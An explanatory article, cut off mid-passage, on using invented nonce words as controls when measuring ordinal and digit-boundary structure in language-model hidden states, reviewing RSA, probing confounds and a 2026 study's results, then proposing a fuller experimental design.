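# Nonce-word controls for ordinal structure in language-model representations

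## Why an ordered pattern in a model's activations needs a control

A nonce-word control repeats a measurement on a language model with invented words, such as "glorp", in place of real ones. Researchers use it to find out where an ordered pattern in the model's activations comes from. In many models, the activations for numbers are arranged roughly from the smallest number to the largest, those for historical years lie along a curve, and those for the seven days of the week form a ring in calendar order. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) treats the weekday ring as the prototype of such shapes.

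If a model's activations for numbers form a neat line, a researcher can't tell from the line alone whether the model has some grasp of magnitude. The same line can also come from an order revealed in the prompt, from the words that appear near number words in ordinary text, from the way numbers are spelled, or from the method used to produce the plot.

### From text to a distance matrix

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they split text. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, while Mistral AI's Mistral 7B uses one token per digit. An invented word usually takes several tokens because the vocabulary has no entry for it.

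Both models convert each token to a vector of 4,096 numbers and pass the vectors through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds that update to the token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden state of "seven" therefore depends on the text before it, including any text that reveals where "seven" ranks, but not on the text after it.

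A hidden state also carries information about the sentence around the word. To average that out, researchers insert each item into several carrier sentences, which are fixed frames such as "The number [N] is a quantity", and take the mean of the item's hidden states, called its centroid. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, computed centroids this way at every layer for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, using five carrier sentences. The distances between all pairs of centroids (325 for 26 items) make up the distance matrix, also called a representational dissimilarity matrix or RDM. The distance may be Euclidean (the straight-line distance between two centroids) or cosine (which compares only their directions). If items further apart in rank also have centroids that are further apart, the model's representations have ordinal structure.

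Representational similarity analysis (RSA) quantifies this. The researcher correlates a template, the distance matrix that a hypothesis predicts, with the measured distance matrix. For four items ranked 1 to 4, the simplest template sets the distance between two items equal to the difference between their ranks.

| Pair | Template | Measured distance | Template, ranked | Measured, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
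| 1–2 | 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| 1–3 | 2 | 0.19 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1–4 | 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 6 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 0.12 | 2 | 3 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 0.09 | 2 | 1 |

The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares the two ranked columns and ignores the size of the distances. Tied values share their average rank, so the three pairs at template distance 1 each get rank 2. The correlation is 15/√(15 × 17.5), or about 0.93, the highest value possible for this template. Every one-step pair is closer than every two-step pair, and both two-step pairs are closer than 1–4, so the correlation is below 1 only because of the ties.

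Four items are still too few to prove anything. The six distances are not independent observations, since each item takes part in three of them. A Mantel test allows for this by shuffling the item labels and counting how often the shuffled data match the template as well as the real data do. Four items have 24 orderings, and a reversed order fits the template equally well, so a perfect match occurs in 2 of the 24 and the lowest possible p-value is 0.083.

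The other common tool is a probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property such as rank from a hidden state **h**, often using only a weighted sum **w**·**h** + b. RSA compares whole arrangements, while a probe searches for any direction along which rank can be read. Researchers can use both methods to detect order, but not to determine how it arose.

### Order from the prompt, order from training

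A prompt can create ordinal structure without stating an order. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed ordinary words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random around an imaginary ring and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long sequence of pairs of neighbouring words. With enough pairs, the words' average hidden states formed the ring. "Apple" and "orange", both fruits, were still close together at layer 6, but by about layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring. When the experiment was repeated with the days of the week in a scrambled order, the calendar ring still appeared in the two strongest directions of variation, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. So a learned order and a prompted one can coexist in the same hidden states, and a single correlation would not show how much each contributes.

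The learned order comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how plain word counts can produce it. They start from a table recording how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict:

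$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words i and j appear in the same short stretch of text, and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word i. Simple embedding models such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector. They approximately learn the strongest eigenvectors of this table, which are its main patterns of variation.

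If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how many months separate them, each row of the 12-by-12 co-occurrence table is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest two waves give each month the cosine and sine of its position in the year as coordinates, which places the months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. When co-occurrence decays exponentially with separation, a wave with wavenumber k has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), where a larger σ means slower decay. Years do not wrap around, so the same argument gives them an open curve.

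Karkada and colleagues confirmed these shapes in embeddings trained on 2.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and found very similar ones in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The proofs cover only the simple embedding models. For large language models, the support is the close match in shape, which is good evidence but doesn't rule out other influences, especially context.

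Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in the co-occurrence table to its chance value, as if "March" had no special tendency to appear near "April". The embeddings still put the months in a circle, in the correct order, because other words carried the information. For example, "ski" often appears near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to reconstruct the calendar, but the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. A researcher therefore cannot remove the order from a real word by deleting the sentences that obviously teach it, because the order is spread across much of the vocabulary. A successful linear probe also doesn't show that a model learned more than co-occurrence, since Karkada and colleagues show that such a probe can recover the year from embeddings that learned nothing else.

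### Spelling, tokens and the analysis itself

Numbers that are close in value also tend to look alike. A pattern that reflects only the surface form of words (their spelling, length and division into tokens) can therefore closely resemble an ordering by magnitude.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with numerical distance on a logarithmic scale and with Levenshtein (edit) distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For example, 100 and 200 are one edit apart. Together the two distances explained about 73% of the variance in the ratings, while numerical distance alone explained 61% and edit distance alone 21%. The separate shares add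 up to more than 73% because the two distances explain some of the same variance, which makes it hard to attribute an ordered pattern to numerical value alone.

Telling the models to treat the digits as an integer lowered the edit-distance share to about 16%, and telling them to treat the digits as a string raised it to 31%, but neither instruction removed the mixture. Marjieh and colleagues chose the range 0 to 999 because each of those numbers is a single token in the models they tested, so the effect of spelling does not require a difference in token count. The effect can also cause errors in practical use. Llama 3.1 8B answered many questions like whether 685 or 791 parts per million is closer to 785, and it chose the number with more similar digits about 37% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

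More radically, the model may store digits rather than quantities. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first examined models' addition errors. When the right answer is 833, a model is more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 834, as though it got one digit wrong. They then trained a separate probe for each digit position. Each probe maps the hidden state to a point on a circle with the digits 0 to 9 spaced around it. On numbers held out of training, these probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time, and probes for digits in most other bases did poorly.

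Levy and Geva also edited the hidden state to move one digit halfway round its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The output changed exactly as intended in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The digit code found by the probe therefore affects the model's output, though Levy and Geva allow that the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

A code for digits alone, with no representation of quantity, would still look partly ordered. The numbers 41, 42 and 43 would cluster together and away from 83 because they share a tens digit. But some distances in the code would not match numerical differences, which helps distinguish it from a representation of quantity. For example, if the circles for tens and units are equally large, 29 is exactly as close to 19 as 18 is.

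Tokenisation also affects the representations of other kinds of item. Karkada and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B, which reads digits separately, gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar hidden states. When they mapped the US states, the strongest direction of variation separated two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, from the others, and they left that direction out of the map.

Finally, the researcher's own method could produce the ordered pattern. In the Weber's law study, Cacioli trained a probe to predict the logarithm of a number from its hidden state. The probe had 4,096 adjustable weights and only 26 values to match, and it fitted them perfectly at every layer. It could have fitted the same values in shuffled order just as well, which is why careful probing studies add control tasks with arbitrary labels. Cacioli recognised this problem and also required the main axis of variation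 among the centroids, which is computed without labels, to line up with magnitude.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects failures of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which standard brain-imaging analyses found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The language-model version uses BERT with random weights. When this untrained network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of it correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe reached nontrivial accuracy. The correlations would probably vanish after a correction for the number of tests. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss, because even a random network preserves some information about its input words.

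Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, showed that a standard way of estimating activity patterns from brain scans puts spurious structure into the similarity matrix used in RSA. Hidden states come directly from the model, so they don't need this regression step. But other analysis choices can still produce false positives. For example, someone who runs RSA at 32 layers and reports only the best one has had 32 opportunities to find a match by chance.

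### Why invented words

One statistical remedy is to keep the real words and estimate how much each explanation contributes. Cacioli did this for numbers and found that log magnitude accounted for 55 to 63% of the variance in the distance matrix, against 8 to 15% for digit count. But this method can only separate explanations that someone has thought to measure, and it works less well when the measures rise together, as quantity and digit count do from 9 to 10.

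The other remedy is to replace the real words with made-up ones. Linguists have done this since 1958, when the psychologist Jean Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, tested whether children learn a rule for plurals or memorise the plurals they hear. Berko made up the word "gutch", so a child who said "gutches" could not be remembering it, as a child who said "witches" might be. In the best-known item, children saw a bird-like creature called a wug, then two of them, and finished a sentence that called for the plural. Among first-graders, 97% said "wugs".

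Among the first-graders, 99% produced "glasses", a real plural, but only 39% produced "tasses", an invented plural that needs the same ending. Real words had made the children's command of that rule look far better than it was.

The same method suits ordinal structure. A nonce word has no neighbours in the training text, so no words like "ski" and "beach" should reveal its position. It also has no rank until an experimenter assigns one. The experimenter can state the order in the text before the test sentence (the ordered condition) or leave it out (the no-order condition). Cacioli (2026) did this alongside real numbers in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*.

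Invented words still do not rule out every other explanation for an ordered pattern. If the four items in the worked example were "glo", "glor", "glorp" and "glorps", their pairwise edit distances would be 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1. These match the rank template exactly, so spelling alone could produce the pattern before the model has read anything about the items' order.

A control has to distinguish the four sources by the pattern each would produce on its own. If the order came only from the prompt, it would disappear in the no-order condition, and it would follow the new ranks when the same words were given different ones. If it came only from spelling, it would stay with the words through both changes. If it came only from pretraining, real words would show the pattern and nonce words would not. If it came only from the analysis, it could also appear in a network with random weights.

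## The nonce-word control in a 2026 study of number representations

Cacioli mainly tested whether a model's activations for numbers show an extra gap where the digit count changes, between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, on top of the gradual increase in distance as numbers get further apart. The study also tested nonce words to check where any such gap comes from.

Cacioli took the question from research on human perception. Since 1957, psychologists have found that people tell two speech sounds apart more easily when the sounds belong to different consonants than when they belong to the same one, even if the physical difference is equal. This effect is called categorical perception. It may occur because learning the categories makes differences near the boundary between them seem larger, or because the input itself changes abruptly there. Numbers are a convenient test of the second explanation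 because 9 and 10 are close in value but differ in their number of digits.

### Models, numbers and sentences

The six models come from five families. Five of the models are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions. The sixth is the base version of Llama 3 8B, which lacks that training. The table gives each model's size, the number of tokens it uses for 9 and for 10, and the best correlation at any layer for each of the study's two main templates.

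| Model | Parameters | Tokens for 9 / 10 | Best smooth fit (ρ) | Best boundary fit (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.0 billion | 1 / 1 | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.2 billion | 2 / 3 | 0.889 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 9.2 billion | 1 / 2 | 0.834 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.6 billion | 1 / 2 | 0.788 | 0.832 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 2 / 3 | 0.600 | 0.698 |
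| Llama-3-8B base | 8.0 billion | 1 / 1 | 0.927 | 0.956 |

The counts for Mistral and Phi include a separate token for the space before the number.

Cacioli used the 17 whole numbers from 4 to 20 for the boundary at 10, and 13 numbers between 70 and 130 for the boundary at 100. Each number went into eight carrier sentences, such as "Approximately {N} cases were observed". Cacioli used four of these to question the models and the other four to obtain the hidden states for the centroids.

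Seventeen centroids give 136 distances at each layer, 66 of them between a one-digit and a two-digit number. The headline results cover the study's "primary layers", a block of 15 to 23 middle layers, depending on the model. The main distance measure was cosine, and Euclidean distance led to the same conclusion at every primary layer.

### The smooth template and the boundary template

The smooth template is the difference between the logarithms of two numbers:

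$$d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j|$$

On this scale, 4 and 5 are more than four times as far apart as 19 and 20. Cacioli had found this kind of compressed spacing in three models in the Weber's law study, so the scale was a reasonable description of a number line with no jump.

The boundary template adds a fixed amount to every pair that crosses the boundary:

$$d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j| + \lambda\, b_{ij}, \qquad \lambda = 1.0$$

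Here $b_{ij}$ is 1 if one number is below 10 and the other is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. With natural logarithms, a few of the predicted distances are:

| Pair | Crosses 10? | Smooth template | Boundary template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | no | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 9 and 10 | yes | 0.105 | 1.105 |
| 10 and 20 | no | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4 and 9 | no | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| 4 and 20 | yes | 1.609 | 2.609 |

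In the smooth template, 9 and 10 are almost as close as 10 and 11. In the boundary template, 9 and 10 are further apart than 4 and 9, the most distant pair of one-digit numbers.

The boundary advantage, Δρ, is the boundary template's Spearman correlation with the measured distances minus the smooth template's. A positive value means the jump improves the fit. Cacioli did not fit λ to the data, so the boundary template had no extra adjustable parameter to improve its fit.

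### What happened at 10 and 100

The boundary template fitted better than the smooth one at every primary layer of all six models. Averaged over those layers, the advantage at 10 ranged from +0.023 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to +0.087 in Phi-3.5-mini. The gains are modest, and the smooth template already fits most of the models well.

Two further analyses support the jump without relying on λ = 1.0. In the first, Cacioli regressed the measured distances on log distance, then added an indicator for crossing the boundary and fitted its coefficient. The indicator explained a further 5 to 27% of the variance. The second compared the distances between neighbouring numbers. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.42 times the average of the other one-step distances in Phi, 2.29 times in Mistral, and between these values in the remaining models. At 15, the same ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07.

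The neighbour comparison is easy to interpret because it needs no template, but it depends on one pair. The number 10 might sit apart from its neighbours only because it is round and common in text. Roundness explains the template result poorly, though, since only 6 of the 66 boundary-crossing pairs include 10.

Cacioli also tried a template that multiplies the distances between one-digit and two-digit numbers instead of adding to them. The additive template fitted better at most primary layers in five of the six models, and the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were split. So most of the models are best described as having a roughly constant extra distance between one-digit and two-digit numbers.

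At 100 the advantage was much larger, from +0.162 in Qwen to +0.476 in Phi, partly because the smooth template fits badly there. Its best correlation among the five instruction-tuned models was 0.442, in Llama, and its best in Mistral was only 0.136. With the boundary term, Mistral's best was still only 0.323. The jump at 100 is therefore a larger part of a pattern that neither template describes very well.

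The token counts complicate the explanation because four of the models use an extra token for 10 and another for 100, so their input changes exactly where the jump appears. The two Llama models use a single token for each number in the study and still show the jump. Cacioli concludes that an extra token strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. The figures at 10 fit this conclusion, since the Llama models have the two smallest advantages, but at 100 Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores +0.319, more than Mistral, Gemma or Qwen, which doesn't fit.

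Cacioli attributes the jump in Llama to the change in character count and written form. But Llama receives "9" and "10" as single arbitrary codes, not as characters, and the codes don't indicate which number is longer. If Llama separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, it must have learned to do so from the text in which those tokens appear, so an effect of surface form in this model is also an effect of pretraining.

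### Controls at 15, at 150 and for temperature

A template with a break might fit better wherever the researcher puts the break. To check this, Cacioli repeated the analysis with false boundaries. For the numbers 11 to 19, with the break at 15, the smooth template fitted better in all six models. This is good evidence that the method doesn't automatically produce the break template's advantage at 10.

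In the control at 150, which used numbers from 130 to 170, all six models had a small positive advantage, from +0.012 to +0.042. These values are far below those at 100, but Mistral's +0.042 is larger than the advantage three of the six models showed at the real boundary at 10. Cacioli suggests that the effect at 100 may extend into the control range, but it's hard to see how, since every number in that range is above 100. A simpler reading is that an advantage of a few hundredths can appear where there is no digit boundary.

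Neither control separates a change in digit count from a change in leading digit. The numbers from 11 to 19 all begin with 1, as do those from 130 to 170. At both real boundaries, the leading digit changes from 9 to 1 as the number gets longer. If models store numbers digit by digit, as Levy and Geva found, the leading 1 shared by 10 to 19 could pull those two-digit numbers together and away from the rest. A false boundary between 19 and 20, or 199 and 200, would change the leading digit but not the length.

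The temperature control was meant to test whether a category in ordinary language can produce a jump by itself. Cacioli used 18 temperatures from −20 to 100 °C and put the boundary at about 22 °C, roughly where "cold" gives way to "hot". The number of digits does not change there. The smooth template fitted better on average in all six models, with Δρ from −0.069 to −0.009. That template can't have used plain log distance in degrees Celsius, since negative numbers have no logarithm. A second set, from 35 to 51 °C with a meaningless break at 43 °C, gave Δρ from −0.065 to −0.054.

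Cacioli describes the two sets of temperature results as equally negative and takes them as evidence against an effect of word meaning. They are nearly equal for the Llama models, but in the other four models the break between hot and cold worsened the fit less than the meaningless break did. The difference was largest in Qwen (−0.009 against −0.063). This weakens the case that "hot" and "cold" have no effect on the geometry, but it doesn't establish that they have one, because the two sets cover very different ranges. Cacioli also acknowledges that the boundary between hot and cold is vague. A sharper distinction, such as singular and plural, would make a better test.

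### Can the models report the boundary?

Cacioli also asked the instruction-tuned models to classify the numbers, for example as single-digit or multi-digit, and presented the two answer options in both orders. Gemma's answers switched at exactly 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12. Llama, Mistral and Phi gave no usable boundary. Since all of them had the jump in their hidden states, Cacioli concluded that a model can have the geometry of a category without being able to report the category.

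The conclusion is weakest for Phi, which was also at chance when asked which of two numbers was larger, because it favoured one answer position regardless of the question. Phi may therefore be unable to use the answer format. Llama and Mistral are better evidence, since they got at least 99.9% of the comparisons right and still failed to classify the numbers. The geometry may also have little effect where it is clearest, since altering it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a large effect on the model's confidence only at early layers.

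### The same measurement with invented words

All of these controls still use real numbers, such as "9" and "10", which each bring together a value, a written form and many uses in the training text. Cacioli therefore ran one more control, labelled E10, as one of the study's 12 exploratory analyses.

Seventeen nonce words, including "glorp", "blicket", "tazmo" and "fenwick", replaced the numbers 4 to 20 and had ranks 1 to 17. In the ordered condition, a preamble giving the complete order came before each carrier sentence. The no-order condition used the carrier sentences alone, so the two conditions differed in whether there was a preamble at all, as well as in whether the order was given.

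Nonce words have no numerical values, so the smooth template became the plain difference in rank. The boundary template again added a jump for pairs on opposite sides of a break. The step from 9 to 10 corresponds to the step from the sixth word to the seventh. A jump of 1.0 is much smaller relative to rank distances, which run up to 16, than to log distances, which run up to 1.6.

The next table gives the boundary advantage in each condition, averaged over the primary layers. The last column is the value for real numbers divided by the value for ordered nonce words.

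| Model | Nonce, no order | Nonce, ordered | Real numbers, 4 to 20 | Real ÷ ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −0.010 | +0.012 | +0.023 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −0.002 | +0.005 | +0.060 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | +0.004 | +0.004 | +0.063 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.010 | +0.017 | +0.035 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −0.023 | +0.007 | +0.087 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B base | −0.008 | +0.004 | +0.032 | 8 |

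These figures measure the jump, whereas ordinal structure is measured by the smooth template's own correlation with the data. On that measure, Cacioli reports no significant geometry in the no-order condition and strong ordinal geometry in the ordered one. The only figure given is for Phi, whose best correlation with the rank template was 0.97. Its best smooth fit for real numbers was only 0.600, so Phi's representations of 17 invented words matched the ranks given in its input more closely than its representations of the numbers 4 to 20 matched log distance.

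The nonce words had no numerical meaning but still produced an ordered pattern in the model's hidden states, so such a pattern doesn't require learned knowledge of magnitude.

### Order as a trace, surface form as an amplifier

Cacioli reads the three conditions as a hierarchy. Nonce words without an order show neither ordinal structure nor a jump, while nonce words with an order show ordinal structure and a very small jump. With real numbers, the change in written form makes the jump about ten times larger. Cacioli concludes that the written form amplifies the jump but is not its only cause.

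The first step of the hierarchy is well supported, but the trace is doubtful. In Gemma the advantage is +0.004 both with and without the order. Cacioli treats the no-order value as negligible, so the identical ordered value should be considered negligible too. All the ordered values, which range from +0.004 to +0.017, are also below the +0.042 that Mistral showed at 150, where there was no boundary. This comparison is only rough because the templates have different scales.

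The ordered value is positive in all six models, which supports the trace. The models are not independent tests, however, because they were all given the same words in the same order, and two are versions of the same Llama model. An oddity in the word list could therefore shift all six values in the same direction, so the chance of six positive values cannot be taken as the 1 in 64 that would apply to independent signs with even odds. There is also no obvious reason for a jump at this position, since a plain ranking of 17 words does not set the first six apart from the rest. Cacioli suggests that the models learn some weak category structure from the order, but does not identify what in the order would create it.

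Cacioli's amplifier claim, that real numbers give an effect 3 to 10 times as large as ordered nonce words, also needs correcting. The ratios in the table range from 1.9 to 16, and only the base Llama model falls between 3 and 10. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even with the most favourable rounding, the ratio stays near 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and above 13 for Gemma. Averaged over the six models, the advantage is 0.050 for real numbers and 0.008 for ordered nonce words, a ratio of about 6, so the published range fits the average but not most of the individual models.

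In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen, supplying an order made a bigger difference than replacing the ordered nonce words with numbers. For Qwen, the advantage rose by 0.027 with the order and by another 0.018 with real numbers. Models with a larger jump for ordered nonce words did not tend to have a larger one for numbers. Qwen and Llama-3-8B-Instruct have the two largest values for ordered nonce words but two of the three smallest for numbers. The table therefore doesn't support the idea that written form amplifies a jump started by order, although six models are too few to rule out such a relationship. Separate effects of order and written form would fit the data just as well.

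Phi is Cacioli's best example of order without a jump, with a rank correlation of 0.97 and an advantage of only +0.007 for the boundary template. This narrow conclusion is sound, because a large break in the middle of the sequence would have made such a close match to evenly spaced ranks very unlikely. But the small advantage doesn't measure how weak the jump is, because the smooth template already correlates at 0.97 at that layer and the boundary template can gain at most 0.03. With real numbers, the boundary template had room to gain at least 0.40. Some of the 12-fold ratio for Phi may come from that difference in room to improve.

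Finally, real numbers differ from ordered nonce words in more than their written form. They have familiar values, and some are much more common than others. In a companion study, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli found that a number's frequency in text strongly predicts how much its representation varies (a correlation of 0.84). The gap between the last two conditions is the combined effect of all the differences between numbers and nonce words, so the table doesn't show that surface form accounts for all of it.

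### Materials missing from the paper

Repeating the nonce control requires the wording of the preamble and the full list of 17 words. The paper doesn't include the preamble's wording and lists only four of the words.

The preamble's wording could change what the result means. It might list the words from smallest to largest, or it might pair each word with a number, as in "glorp means 4". Pairing would put real digits back into the prompt, so a jump between the words for 9 and 10 could come from the numerals. Cacioli describes the words as holding ordinal positions that correspond to the values 4 to 20, which is compatible with either wording.

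The word list matters because length, spelling and token count might happen to vary with rank. If the first six words were shorter than the others, they could form a group of their own. The no-order results make a strong effect like this unlikely, but an effect as small as +0.004 would be hard to exclude. The method section also doesn't specify which token's hidden state represents a word that takes several tokens. Cacioli names a public GitHub repository for all the study's code and stimuli, in a directory called "m3_pilot", which should contain these details.

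## Choosing the conditions and what each comparison can show

The digit-boundary study compared nonce words alone, nonce words after an ordered preamble, and real numbers. Several things change at once between these conditions, so a difference in the results has several possible causes. A better design uses more conditions, with fewer changes from one to the next.

The table below crosses five kinds of word with four kinds of information about order. Each cell gives what the condition measures.

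| Word type | No list | List, order declared arbitrary | Ordered list | New assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals ("4" to "20") | The pattern to explain | Whether listing disturbs it | Learned and stated order in agreement | Learned and stated order in conflict |
| Number words ("four" to "twenty") | The same values without digits | Whether listing disturbs them | Agreement without digits | Conflict without digits |
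| Unrelated nouns | Geometry of ordinary meaning | Meaning plus earlier mention | A stated order in familiar words | Whether geometry follows ranks or nouns |
| Weekdays given a new order | The learned order | Learned order plus earlier mention | A new order against the learned one | A second new order against the learned one |
| Nonce words | Accidental order in the spelling | Earlier mention and list position | A stated order with no learned one | Whether geometry follows ranks or words |

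"No list" means the prompt contains only the carrier sentences. In the next column, the preamble lists the words with a note that their order has no meaning. A new assignment repeats the ordered-list condition with the same words in different ranks.

Few studies need all twenty cells. Eight would cover most questions: numerals and number words without a list, nouns without a list and with an ordered one, and the whole nonce row. The most useful comparisons are these:

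| Comparison | What changes | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce words: no list → arbitrary list | Each word gains an earlier mention and a place in a list | The effect of mention and list position |
| Nonce words: arbitrary list → ordered list | The preamble now gives the sequence a meaning | The effect of the stated order |
| Nonce words: ordered list → new assignment | Which word has which rank | Whether the geometry follows the ranks or the words |
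| No list: numerals → number words | Digits, length, tokens and frequency, but not value | How far the pattern depends on digits |
| No list: numerals → frequency-matched nouns | Value, digits and word class, but not frequency | Whether frequency alone could produce the pattern |
| Ordered list: nouns → nonce words | Meaning and familiarity, but not the stated order | Whether unfamiliar words take up an order less well |
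| Weekdays: no list → new order | The prompt now contradicts the learned order | How far a prompt can override training |
| Numerals without a list → ordered nonce words | Nearly everything | Very little by itself |

### A matched list without order

An ordered preamble gives the ranks, but it also mentions every test word before the carrier sentence. When the model reaches "glorp" in the carrier sentence, its attention layers can attend to the earlier "glorp" and copy information from it, including information about the words beside it. The bare no-order condition has no earlier "glorp". Comparing the two conditions therefore mixes the effect of the order with the effect of the earlier mention.

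A matched list separates them. One preamble might begin "Here are seventeen words, from smallest to largest", and the other "Here are seventeen words, in no particular order". The same words follow in the same sequence. If S is a condition's score for ordinal structure, the total difference splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{ordered}} - S_{\text{bare}} = (S_{\text{ordered}} - S_{\text{matched}}) + (S_{\text{matched}} - S_{\text{bare}})$$

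Suppose the scores are 0.02 without a list, 0.45 with the matched list and 0.60 with the ordered list. A researcher who tested only the no-list and ordered-list conditions would attribute the full gain of 0.58 to the stated order, although the ordered list scores only 0.15 higher than the matched one.

The matched list could plausibly score high. Park and colleagues got a model to represent words in a ring by showing it pairs of neighbours, without ever stating an order. Words printed in a fixed sequence also have neighbours, and the model may track their positions regardless of the preamble. To remove list position as well, the researcher can reshuffle the arbitrary list before every carrier sentence. Each word is then still mentioned earlier but has no stable place, and averaging over many shuffles cancels most of the remaining position effect.

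Lewis and Mitchell (2024) provide a precedent in their study of model behaviour, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They gave models puzzles in rearranged alphabets and had to print each alphabet in the prompt. They also printed the alphabet for the ordinary a-to-z puzzles, under the same label of "fictional alphabet", so the presence of a list could not explain a difference in accuracy between the two kinds of puzzle.

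### What a null without order is worth

Nonce words presented without a list should show no ordinal structure, and Cacioli describes that outcome as a sign that the control worked. If the words do line up with their assigned ranks, their spelling or length probably happens to follow those ranks, and the researcher should change the words or the assignment.

The null result is little evidence of where the order of real numbers comes from, because we would expect it whether that order comes from the prompt or from pretraining. The prompt gives the nonce words no order, and they did not appear in the model's pretraining data.

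A null result is also likely for arithmetic reasons. The correlation between any fixed distance matrix and the rank template averages exactly zero over all possible assignments of ranks to words, because each pair of words receives each pair of ranks equally often and so has the same average template value. The same holds for the boundary template, so the average boundary advantage is also zero. A single random assignment will usually give values near zero, regardless of how the model represents the words.

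The null therefore means only that the words' geometry doesn't match the assigned ranks. The words could still form tight clusters by first letter or by number of tokens.

### From numerals to nonce words in smaller steps

Replacing "9" with "glorp" removes the numeral's value, its frequency in text, its status as a number and its length in digits. If a pattern disappears after the replacement, the loss of any of these four properties could be responsible. The intermediate conditions between numerals and nonce words remove fewer properties at a time.

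Frequency is a plausible explanation for the number line because small numbers are much more common than large ones. Cacioli tested it in the Weber's law study with 26 nouns, one for each number. An algorithm paired nouns with numbers to make their estimated log probabilities as close as possible, and the two sets of frequencies had a rank correlation of 0.89. The nouns did not form a similar line, as they should have if frequency produced the number line. Their distances correlated at 0.41 to 0.66 with a template based on meaning, but only at 0.04 to 0.17 with one based on frequency rank.

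This is good evidence that frequency alone doesn't produce the pattern, but it isn't evidence that numerical value does, because the nouns lack digits as well as numerical value. The correlations with meaning also show that unrelated real words already have an arrangement, which competes with any order stated in a prompt.

Another of the study's robustness controls, a shuffled-magnitude check, tested whether the geometry followed the number or the carrier sentence around it. The geometry correlated at 0.93 with token identity and at about zero with the carrier sentence. This rules out the carrier sentences as the source of the geometry, but a code based entirely on spelling would pass the same check.

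Digit count explained far less of the distance matrix than log magnitude did, so it can't explain the whole number line. It could still explain a jump at 10, and at most layers Cacioli found a large difference at digit boundaries (Cohen's d above 0.8, meaning the averages differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations).

A single-token check changed the fit by only 0.006, which Cacioli takes to rule out tokenisation. That check could show little, because 25 of the 26 numbers are already single tokens in Llama and none are in Mistral.

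Cacioli lists a check on units among the controls that passed, but the result is also a reason for caution, because the models' representations of duration depended heavily on the written form. Two equal durations in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", had less similar hidden states than two unequal durations in the same unit.

That result makes number words an important condition, since "nine" keeps the value of "9" without the digit. Cacioli planned to test number words in the Weber's law study but didn't run the test. Number words would be especially useful for studying the jump at 10, because their length increases sharply after ten, not at it. "Nine" has four letters, "ten" has three and "eleven" has six. A jump caused by letter count should fall between ten and eleven. If it stays between nine and ten, letter count is not the cause, though the model may have carried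 the jump over from the numerals, which it has learned to treat as equivalent to the words.

### Nonce words with a length jump

Cacioli's idea that written form amplifies a weak effect of order needs to be tested directly, by building the change in form into the nonce words.

The first six of 17 words could have four letters each, like "frup", and the other eleven could have eight, like "tolvinas". Word length then changes between the sixth and seventh words, the same position where the digit count changes in the series from 4 to 20, between 9 and 10. A second list keeps all the words the same length. A third moves the length change to another position, such as between the eleventh and twelfth words, to check whether the gap in the activations moves with it.

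The researcher then measures the size of the gap for both the length-jump list (J) and the equal-length list (E), each with an ordered and a matched preamble. The amplifier account makes a prediction about this quantity:

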